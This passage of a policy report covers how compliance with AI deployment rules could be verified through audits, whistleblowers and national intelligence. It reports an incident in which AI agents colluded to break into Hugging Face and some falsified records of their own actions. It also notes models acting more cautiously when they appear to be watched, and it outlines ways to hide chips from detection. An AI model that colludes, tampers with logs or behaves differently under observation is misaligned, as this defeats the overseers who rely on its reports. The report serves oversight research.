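| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; samples of logs; records of decisions and chip use; staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
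| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

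They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They say the companies closest to the front should aim for AAL-2 in the near term. These might be the companies that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

AAL-2 comes close to what the deployment rule needs. In one sample conclusion at this level, the auditors reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. They would also compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models, which would expose a simple substitution. However, they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical, so they could miss an unevaluated model running on 6,000 undeclared chips.

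It would be unsafe to assume that a rival government is this honest. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for that case, with cooperation between the United States and China as their example. It would rely heavily on technical verification. Chips would attest to what they ran, logs would reveal any tampering, and specialists would take apart sample hardware to look for hidden modifications. Several audit teams would work independently, and some would try to defeat the verification equipment. Rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for chips would help detect undeclared sites, and government intelligence might help too.

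An audit at the top level is thus already a layered scheme, and it depends on the same equipment as technical verification, which is not yet ready. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Late 2027 looks optimistic given the state of the equipment.

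### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors know that the companies that hire them can replace them for being too strict. After the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, most people accepted that this can affect auditors' work. The size of the effect is harder to establish, because outsiders rarely have a second measurement to compare with the auditor's.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. For the textile plants that made up most of the sample, an honest audit would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently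 reporting measurements they had not taken.

The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

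Near the end, the researchers ran back-checks on plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of those plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the back-checks were above it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

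The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. The improvement did not come just from hiring better auditors, because some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Some false reporting persisted. Under the new system, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

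Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was just above the limit. The plants that cut pollution were therefore the ones likely to face these penalties if auditors reported honestly.

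Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors part of its rules in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments. The new guidelines also require a second check of the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, which Duflo and colleagues believe exists in every market for third-party audits. But they tested their reforms only as a package, so the experiment cannot show that central payment would work without back-checks, and they expected some of the parts to achieve little alone. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, and that auditors and back-checkers might begin to collude over time.

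The back-checks would be the hardest part to transfer to AI audits. A second team could measure the same chimney ten days later and compare both readings with a legal limit. A second team could likewise rerun a fifth of an AI auditor's automated tests. But if one auditor considers a company's safety culture adequate and another does not, no measurement can settle the disagreement. Random assignment also requires a pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, whereas few organisations can audit a frontier developer. Auditors need time to learn how such a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this learning takes a lot of time.

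Brundage and colleagues borrow several safeguards from finance. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company, fees would not depend on the findings, and people moving between developers and audit firms would face a cooling-off period. A supervisory body would inspect the auditors' work, the nearest equivalent to a back-check for matters of judgement, and could withdraw their accreditation. They also called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which the audited company does not pay the auditor directly. Other fields commonly treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if a single client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees, but this rule may be impractical for now because a specialist in frontier AI has very few possible clients.

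### An outside inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the incident, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. METR evaluates AI models and takes no payment for such assessments, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

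Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned, cooperated and concealed their actions. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

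Within those limits, the investigators had access that few outside evaluators get. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down, or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

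Third-party auditors established that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them rather than to steal the answers, an aim that a power meter could not have revealed.

The investigation also shows how an auditor can test whether the evidence is complete. For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After the team pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. The team then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded from this that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Without that check, their conclusions would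 have depended on OpenAI's choice of what to hand over.

Some agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. METR found no successful large-scale tampering but could not rule it out. Auditors have long had to consider whether a company doctored its records, but the possibility that its product did so is new. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the team relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5 percent of the attackers. These assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the assistants' analysis was deceptive.

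OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It stands by those conclusions, but acknowledges that while drafting it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. METR had refused a fee, which removed one source of pressure, but it still needed companies to grant access in future.

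When the report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes, and suggested that a law might be needed to require it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a milder proposal, in which companies would log incidents of AI misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the companies' work.

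### Scarce auditors and moving targets

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm that a slowdown in AI development was real. Krywko collected reactions from people who do or study such work in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work. By that standard, there are far too few auditors. The Frontier Model Forum also said in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

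Brundage and colleagues propose assembling teams from several organisations, with one lead auditor responsible for the result. Security testers, accounting firms and law firms already have some of the skills needed. People who recently left an AI company could take on a narrow technical task under someone else's direction, which would relax the cooling-off rule. Automation would let the available auditors do more, but the experience at OpenAI suggests that AI assistants can make an investigation much faster while adding errors that are hard to find.

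Even a full team of auditors might lack adequate methods. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. A model might therefore behave more cautiously in an auditor's tests than it does with other users.

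Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of use do not let anyone anticipate new problems. Sampling and deliberate testing may work better together. Auditors could sample ordinary use from sources such as the stored records that recomputation requires, provided that customers' privacy could be protected, and they could use deliberate tests to look for dangers that no customer has yet encountered.

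Auditors' dependence on access is harder to fix. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact shows that the evaluators would not be truly independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects political and commercial interests to influence what is redacted. Both also worry that auditors who work in the company's offices will befriend its staff. Yet Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people most of all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. The more time auditors spend with staff, the more they are likely to learn, but the harder it may become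 to write a damning report. Rotating auditors would make it easier for them to stay critical, but they would learn somewhat less from staff.

Developers have a legitimate worry that auditors will leak their secrets, perhaps to a competitor that uses the same firm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it may be impossible to replicate a test exactly if doing so would reveal techniques or infrastructure that a company can't safely share. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies routinely give financial auditors and potential buyers access to their books. AI auditors could work on site or on monitored computers, see only the part of the business they are examining, and face penalties for a breach. Confidential computing could protect secrets during an evaluation. These precautions are more convincing to a company audited under its own country's law than to a state that suspects the auditors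 of working for a rival.

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal safety processes. This is reasonable, since outside assessors who have six days cannot know a system as well as the people who built it. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditing replaces neither internal safety work nor regulation. The more important disagreement is over who decides when an audit takes place. In the practice the Forum describes, developers engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. A regulator enforcing the deployment rule could not leave that choice to the developer, which might schedule the assessment for after the launch.

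## Whistleblower channels

An employee who knew that a company had launched an AI system before evaluating its risks could tell a regulator the same day, without waiting for an auditor. For the report to be useful, the employee must know something relevant, recognise it as a violation, and get the information to someone who can act on it and finds it convincing. Protection from retaliation comes after the report but affects every earlier step, because people who expect to lose their jobs tend to stay quiet.

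Any of these steps can fail. At the developer with 20,000 AI chips, an engineer might know that 6,000 of them are running a new model but assume that somebody evaluated it. A colleague who knows that nobody did might believe that a confidentiality agreement forbids telling the government. Someone else might report the violation to the manager who ordered it.

### Who would know

Baker and colleagues worked out which employees would have information about each kind of violation. They treat the first two checks together because largely the same people would notice a false declaration and a declared use that breaks the rule.

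| Violation | Employees likely to know |
|---|---|
| A declared use is misdescribed or breaks the rule | Researchers and engineers on the declared work; officials and managers who ordered or coordinated the violation; anyone who worked on fooling the verification devices |
| A declared cluster has undeclared uses | Researchers and engineers on the hidden work, or on declared work altered to conceal it; the officials, managers and device experts above; staff who run the cluster |
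| An undeclared cluster exists | Most of the people above; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

The violation in the last row has the most potential witnesses, and it is the one that devices are worst at detecting. Electricians who wired a hidden data center, for example, know where it is. Efforts to hide a data center can also create more witnesses. A state that built one underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, whose staff could report it.

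Tampering with hardware also involves people who could report it. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing design normally needs several layers of approval, so many people at the manufacturer would learn of it. Few people have the necessary skills. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another thought Europe had at least 200. A Verifier could plausibly identify most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to report.

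### How many insiders it takes

Suppose n people know about a violation, and each independently has a chance p of reporting it. The sampling formula for recomputation applies here too, with people in place of segments, so the Verifier gets at least one report with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each insider has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 95 percent with 300 insiders but only 18 percent with 20. For 20 insiders to match 300, each would have to be about 14 times as likely to report.

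Three hundred people is a realistic size for a large AI project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define a contributor differently, and the lists probably leave out people such as data center staff. But many contributors would know nothing about a particular violation. OpenAI listed 85 of the 287 as core contributors. If only those 85 knew, and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting the violation, the chance of at least one report would fall from 94 to 57 percent.

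The formula's assumption of independence is a bigger problem than the 1 percent figure, which is only an illustration. People at one company share managers, lawyers and contracts, and often beliefs about their work. Suppose half of all violators control their staff so tightly that nobody ever reports, while at the other half each insider has a 2 percent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of a report from 300 insiders falls from 95 percent to about 50 percent, and adding another thousand insiders would barely raise it.

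When many people know about a violation, each can become less likely to report it if everyone assumes that somebody else will. A Prover that expects whistleblowers will also try to limit how many people know. Baker and colleagues warn that it might confine the violation to a few well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance, perhaps for ordinary security reasons.

Automation could shrink n without any such effort. As AI systems take over more software engineering and AI research, fewer people see the work. Baker and colleagues expect some to remain, including the organisation's leaders, overseers of AI deployments, and the staff who build and maintain data centers. If they are right, the first two rows of the table will lose people much faster than the last. Whistleblowers could still expose a secret building, but perhaps hardly anyone would know that a declared cluster was running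 the wrong model.

One possible remedy is to require developers to train automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Baker and colleagues note that a Prover could remove or skip this training, though whoever did so would become a potential witness. A thousand copies of one model should not be counted as a thousand insiders, because they share the same training, and if one stays silent the others probably will too.

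### Getting a report out safely

A domestic regulator can open a hotline, but when whistleblowers contact a foreign Verifier, their government may read or block the messages before they arrive. Baker and colleagues point out that standard tools for private communication, such as the anonymity network Tor, do not protect someone who is being watched on camera or whose computer the state has compromised.

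One proposal is for whistleblowers to talk to the Verifier in person. The Verifier would secure a building near the Prover's offices, and the Prover would agree to send relevant employees there at regular intervals. If only whistleblowers went, each visit would identify a whistleblower. If all relevant employees make routine visits of equal length, the Prover can't tell which of them reported something.

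A dishonest Prover might leave out the people who know most, or send impostors. The Verifier could look up employees' publications and social media, test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. The visitors could also reveal the deception. It would be impractical for every employee to visit from the largest firms in the supply chain, such as the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, which have around 100,000 employees each. The Verifier would instead concentrate on the most relevant staff. Tools such as Tor might be good enough for people whom the Prover does not watch closely.

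Even with a safe way to make contact, employees can report a violation only if they recognise it. The electrician knows the address of the data center but not whether it appears in the declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees check their employer's claims about the work they do. In one version, the Prover loads material such as training code and the allocation of chips between projects onto a personal computer. The employee reads the relevant part while a representative of each side supervises from a position where they can't see the screen. This lets the Verifier know that the employee has looked without learning the secrets, and makes it hard for the Prover to use the session to intimidate the employee. The Verifier also takes a hash of the files to confirm that they match the declaration it received.

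The Prover needs some assurance that the Verifier will not use the visits to steal technology. The two sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, including a general description of the violation and enough detail to investigate it. Employees could not hand over digital copies of models, data or code, except through technology that keeps the contents confidential. The two sides could also agree on which questions the Verifier may ask, and employees could tell the Prover if the Verifier's staff pressed for trade secrets.

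Baker and colleagues also suggest ways to make people more willing to report violations, such as training, statements from political and industry leaders that reporting is legitimate, and money. To discourage invented allegations, the Verifier would pay only for reports it could confirm independently. However, someone who saw a small part of a well-hidden violation, who may be the most valuable kind of witness, would have the least reason to expect payment. A person who informs on a government may also need to leave the country, so the scheme might include asylum or refugee status, though that would do little for relatives who stay behind.

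Interviews can expose violations that employees do not intend to report. The Verifier asks several people the same narrow questions, such as what their cluster was used for in a certain week, and looks for conflicting answers. Baker and colleagues treat interviews as a separate layer of verification because they fail if everyone involved can lie well, whereas whistleblower programmes fail if everyone involved is loyal. Reliable lie detectors would strengthen interviews, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because they could be abused.

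The routine visits depend on the Prover's consent. If a state refuses them, its rivals can still listen to anyone who gets in touch and recruit spies, but informants lose the protection that comes from everyone making the same trip. Baker and colleagues are also unsure whether any mix of incentives would overcome a state's major effort to divide up knowledge and select staff for loyalty.

### What corporate fraud suggests

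Nobody has run such a programme for AI, so the best evidence on insiders comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced how each came to light. By their count, employees accounted for 17 percent of detections, auditors for 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, for 7 percent.

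Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under US law, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. This option is especially relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported that, as a result, they were fired, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

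Tips played a still larger role in the cases covered by *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 1,921 cases that fraud examiners had investigated around the world. Tips led to the discovery of 43 percent of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. External audits discovered 3 percent. But these were mostly cases of people cheating their own employer, who usually wants to hear about it, unlike an AI developer or government that has broken a rule on purpose.

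The surveys include only frauds that somebody discovered, so these figures don't show that whistleblowers catch 43 percent of all violations or that they are 14 times as effective as auditors. The surveys omit frauds that both insiders and auditors missed, as well as frauds that never happened because a manager expected an audit.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They compared other companies with former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Those clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which made frauds already under way more likely to surface. Even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so the true share that comes to light may be lower.

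If employees exposed 17 percent of that third, they exposed about 6 percent of all frauds. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different samples. Still, it is far below the 95 percent that the formula gives for 300 insiders, even though large companies have thousands of employees. Either very few of them know about a typical fraud, or those who know seldom report it.

The SEC's reward programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information helps to bring in. Baker and colleagues cite awards of $600 million in 2023, which implies at least $2 billion in penalties. In the 2024 fiscal year, awards fell to about $255 million, shared by 47 people. The total varies so much partly because a few cases dominate it; one person received $279 million in 2023. Like the surveys, award totals don't measure the violations that nobody reported.

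### What the law protects

A company can keep insiders quiet without doing anything illegal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the law offered little protection, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements were silencing them, and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

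The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would address both complaints. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Senator Chris Coons's office says in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage reports to the government. The bill would stop companies from enforcing such agreements against someone who makes a protected report.

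It covers violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that one of these has occurred. The employee can report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or someone inside the company with the authority to investigate.

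In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. California's SB 53, which is already in force, protects reports of danger only if the risk is "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53.

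The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of law in listed areas, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a tool for anonymous reports in November 2025, before the extended protection was due to apply.

| Law or proposal | What a protected report may concern | Status in December 2026 |
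|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Breaches of federal law connected with AI; security lapses; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A bill, with referral to a Senate committee as its last listed action |
| Defence-bill amendment | Nearly the same | Proposed in June 2026; the defence bill was not yet law in early December |
| California's SB 53 | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
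| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | Protection scheduled to apply from August 2, 2026; reporting tool already open |

The status of the separate bill comes from BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) did not release a negotiated text of the defence bill until December 8, so the amendment had no legal force before then, even if the negotiators kept it.

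These differences would matter to an employee who learned that the developer with 20,000 chips had skipped its risk evaluation. If the deployment rule were federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the employee's report whether or not the model was dangerous. If it were state law, the report would have to meet the danger test. SB 53 would protect the report only if the employee had reason to fear a catastrophe or the skipped evaluation also breached SB 53. The simplest solution would be for the compliance regime to protect any report that a developer has broken the regime's rules.

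The danger test in the federal bill also includes an unusual condition, that the company must have failed to respond appropriately. For decades, US law has protected federal employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger. It does not impose this condition, and courts have not required employees to show that a catastrophe was coming. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object that the employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost anything it had done, such as setting up a committee. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the condition, and their case is strong because an engineer is much better placed to recognise a dangerous model than to judge what the board did about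 it.

### Who has protection, and from what

Legal definitions of a whistleblower can exclude the people in the best position to notice a violation. California's SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out an electrician, for example, although the state's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal acts. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and people who work for suppliers.

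The federal bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Gitau and colleagues worry about outside evaluators, who often test a model under an unpaid partnership and have no employment contract with its developer. These evaluators may be the first to see that a company reported only its favourable results. The METR researchers who investigated OpenAI without a fee are in roughly this position. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone given access to a non-public system by its developer under a written agreement.

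Earlier US law shows how a narrow definition can leave whistleblowers unprotected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron, protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. According to Gitau and colleagues, two of the senators behind its whistleblower provision complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover employees of subsidiaries.

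Retaliation is hard to prove even for people the law clearly covers. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies, and was unrelated to the objections. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation, and that other employees will have noticed.

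Under the federal bill, an employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, not that it was the sole cause. Gitau and colleagues would add a California rule that presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, unless the employer can show otherwise. They would also let courts keep employees in their jobs while a case continues. The EU directive already presumes retaliation, with no such time limit, once a whistleblower has shown that the report came before the harm.

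Employees who win their cases would get their jobs back, along with damages and twice their lost pay. But much of the pay at AI companies is equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether lost pay includes unvested shares. The most senior staff, who may know the most, could therefore face the largest losses. The sums are small for employers. Gitau and colleagues give an example of a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, and a $600,000 payout would be a ten-thousandth of that. They propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and possible prison terms for managers who retaliate.

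Many AI researchers in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa. If they lose their job, they could lose the right to live in the country, and damages several years later would not undo that. Gitau and colleagues recommend giving employees temporary permission to stay and work as soon as they file a credible complaint. This is a domestic version of the asylum that Baker and colleagues suggest for international whistleblowers, and both protections have to start before the investigation ends.

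A confidentiality agreement can frighten employees into silence even if it is unenforceable. The bill's ban on enforcing these agreements helps employees who know about it and are willing to risk a dispute. Gitau and colleagues propose making it illegal to impose such terms at all, as an SEC rule already does for terms that restrict reports to the SEC.

### Going public

Some insiders skip official channels. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct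 and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

Within two days, people familiar with negotiations in the Senate were describing the resignation as the main motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Public warnings can create pressure for a rule in this way, but the warning that spread so widely concerned the companies' priorities and the dangers of the technology. An inspector could not use it to decide which cluster to visit or which evaluation to repeat, because enforcing a rule requires knowing which model was running, where and when.

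The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not address public disclosure, so an employee who went to the press could not count on its protection. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official channels have failed to act within a reasonable time, if the danger is serious and imminent, or if the employee reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They would not protect disclosures of classified information. The EU directive has broadly similar conditions. Employees who can eventually go public have some leverage over a regulator that ignores them. In an international regime, though, a public accusation could reveal secrets that the Prover had allowed employees to discuss only with the Verifier, and the Prover might withdraw from the visits in response.

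### Mistaken and malicious reports

A larger workforce makes false alarms more likely, as well as reports of real violations. If each of 300 employees at an honest developer has a 0.1 percent chance of mistakenly reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one such report is about 26 percent. These mistakes are easy to make, since an engineer who sees an unfamiliar model on 6,000 chips may not know that another team has already evaluated it. Letting employees check the declaration should prevent some of these mistakes.

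The volume of tips can be a problem. The SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. A state could deliberately flood a rival's reporting channel, or send loyal employees with false stories to waste inspections and learn what the Verifier already suspects.

Strict penalties for being wrong would reduce the number of false reports but would also silence people who had seen only part of a real violation. Protecting employees who reasonably believe their reports and paying rewards only for confirmed reports work well together. An employee who makes an honest mistake keeps the job but earns nothing, and someone who invents a story is unlikely to be paid.

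## What national intelligence contributes

An intelligence service can look for evidence without waiting for a whistleblower to come forward. For the first three checks, this mostly adds to evidence that devices, auditors and employees can supply. It matters most for the fourth, the search for undeclared clusters, because nobody can attach a meter to a building or send an auditor there without knowing it exists.

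*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that a state can use without the suspect's consent: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. It classes all five as "national technical means", a term that arms control treaties use more narrowly.

### The footprint of 20,000 hidden chips

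Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which has to leave the building, so cooling equipment is the best clue to a data center in satellite images. Thermal images may provide another clue, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), because a working data center can stay within a narrow temperature range all day. The paper rates both kinds of imaging as feasible within a year. But analysts are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centers from others in these images, and may not always be able to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

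If the developer with 20,000 declared chips hid another 20,000 H100s at a single site, they would draw about 20 megawatts, the same as the declared chips and roughly as much as 16,000 American homes. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the building would cover only about 4,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so an array of towers beside such a small building would look odd.

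Newer chips draw more power but do more computation per watt. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips needs about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip, and each chip performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100. Replacing the developer's 20,000 hidden H100s one for one would take about 33 megawatts, but 8,000 Blackwells could match their computing power with about 13 megawatts.

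Satellites may not reliably detect data centers smaller than 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten base this limit on a single classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

The developer could also disperse the chips.

| Sign | One site with 20,000 H100s | 20 sites with 1,000 each | 200 sites with 100 each |
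|---|---|---|---|
| Power per site | 20 megawatts | 1 megawatt | 0.1 megawatts |
| Cooling | Towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| Space per site | About 4,000 square metres | A small commercial building | A 12-metre container |
| What it could pass for | One of 335 to 1,325 large data centers worldwide, by a 2023 estimate | One of many thousands of smaller data centers, or another business | One of millions of mid-size electricity customers |

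Dispersal hides the cooling equipment and power draw of each site, but the developer still has to buy 20,000 chips. Dispersal also requires more buildings, deliveries and technicians, so more people could give the secret away. It would be easier for someone evading the deployment rule than for someone hiding a large training run. Copies of a finished model can serve users from separate places, but chips in a training run exchange data constantly, which is difficult across 200 sites.

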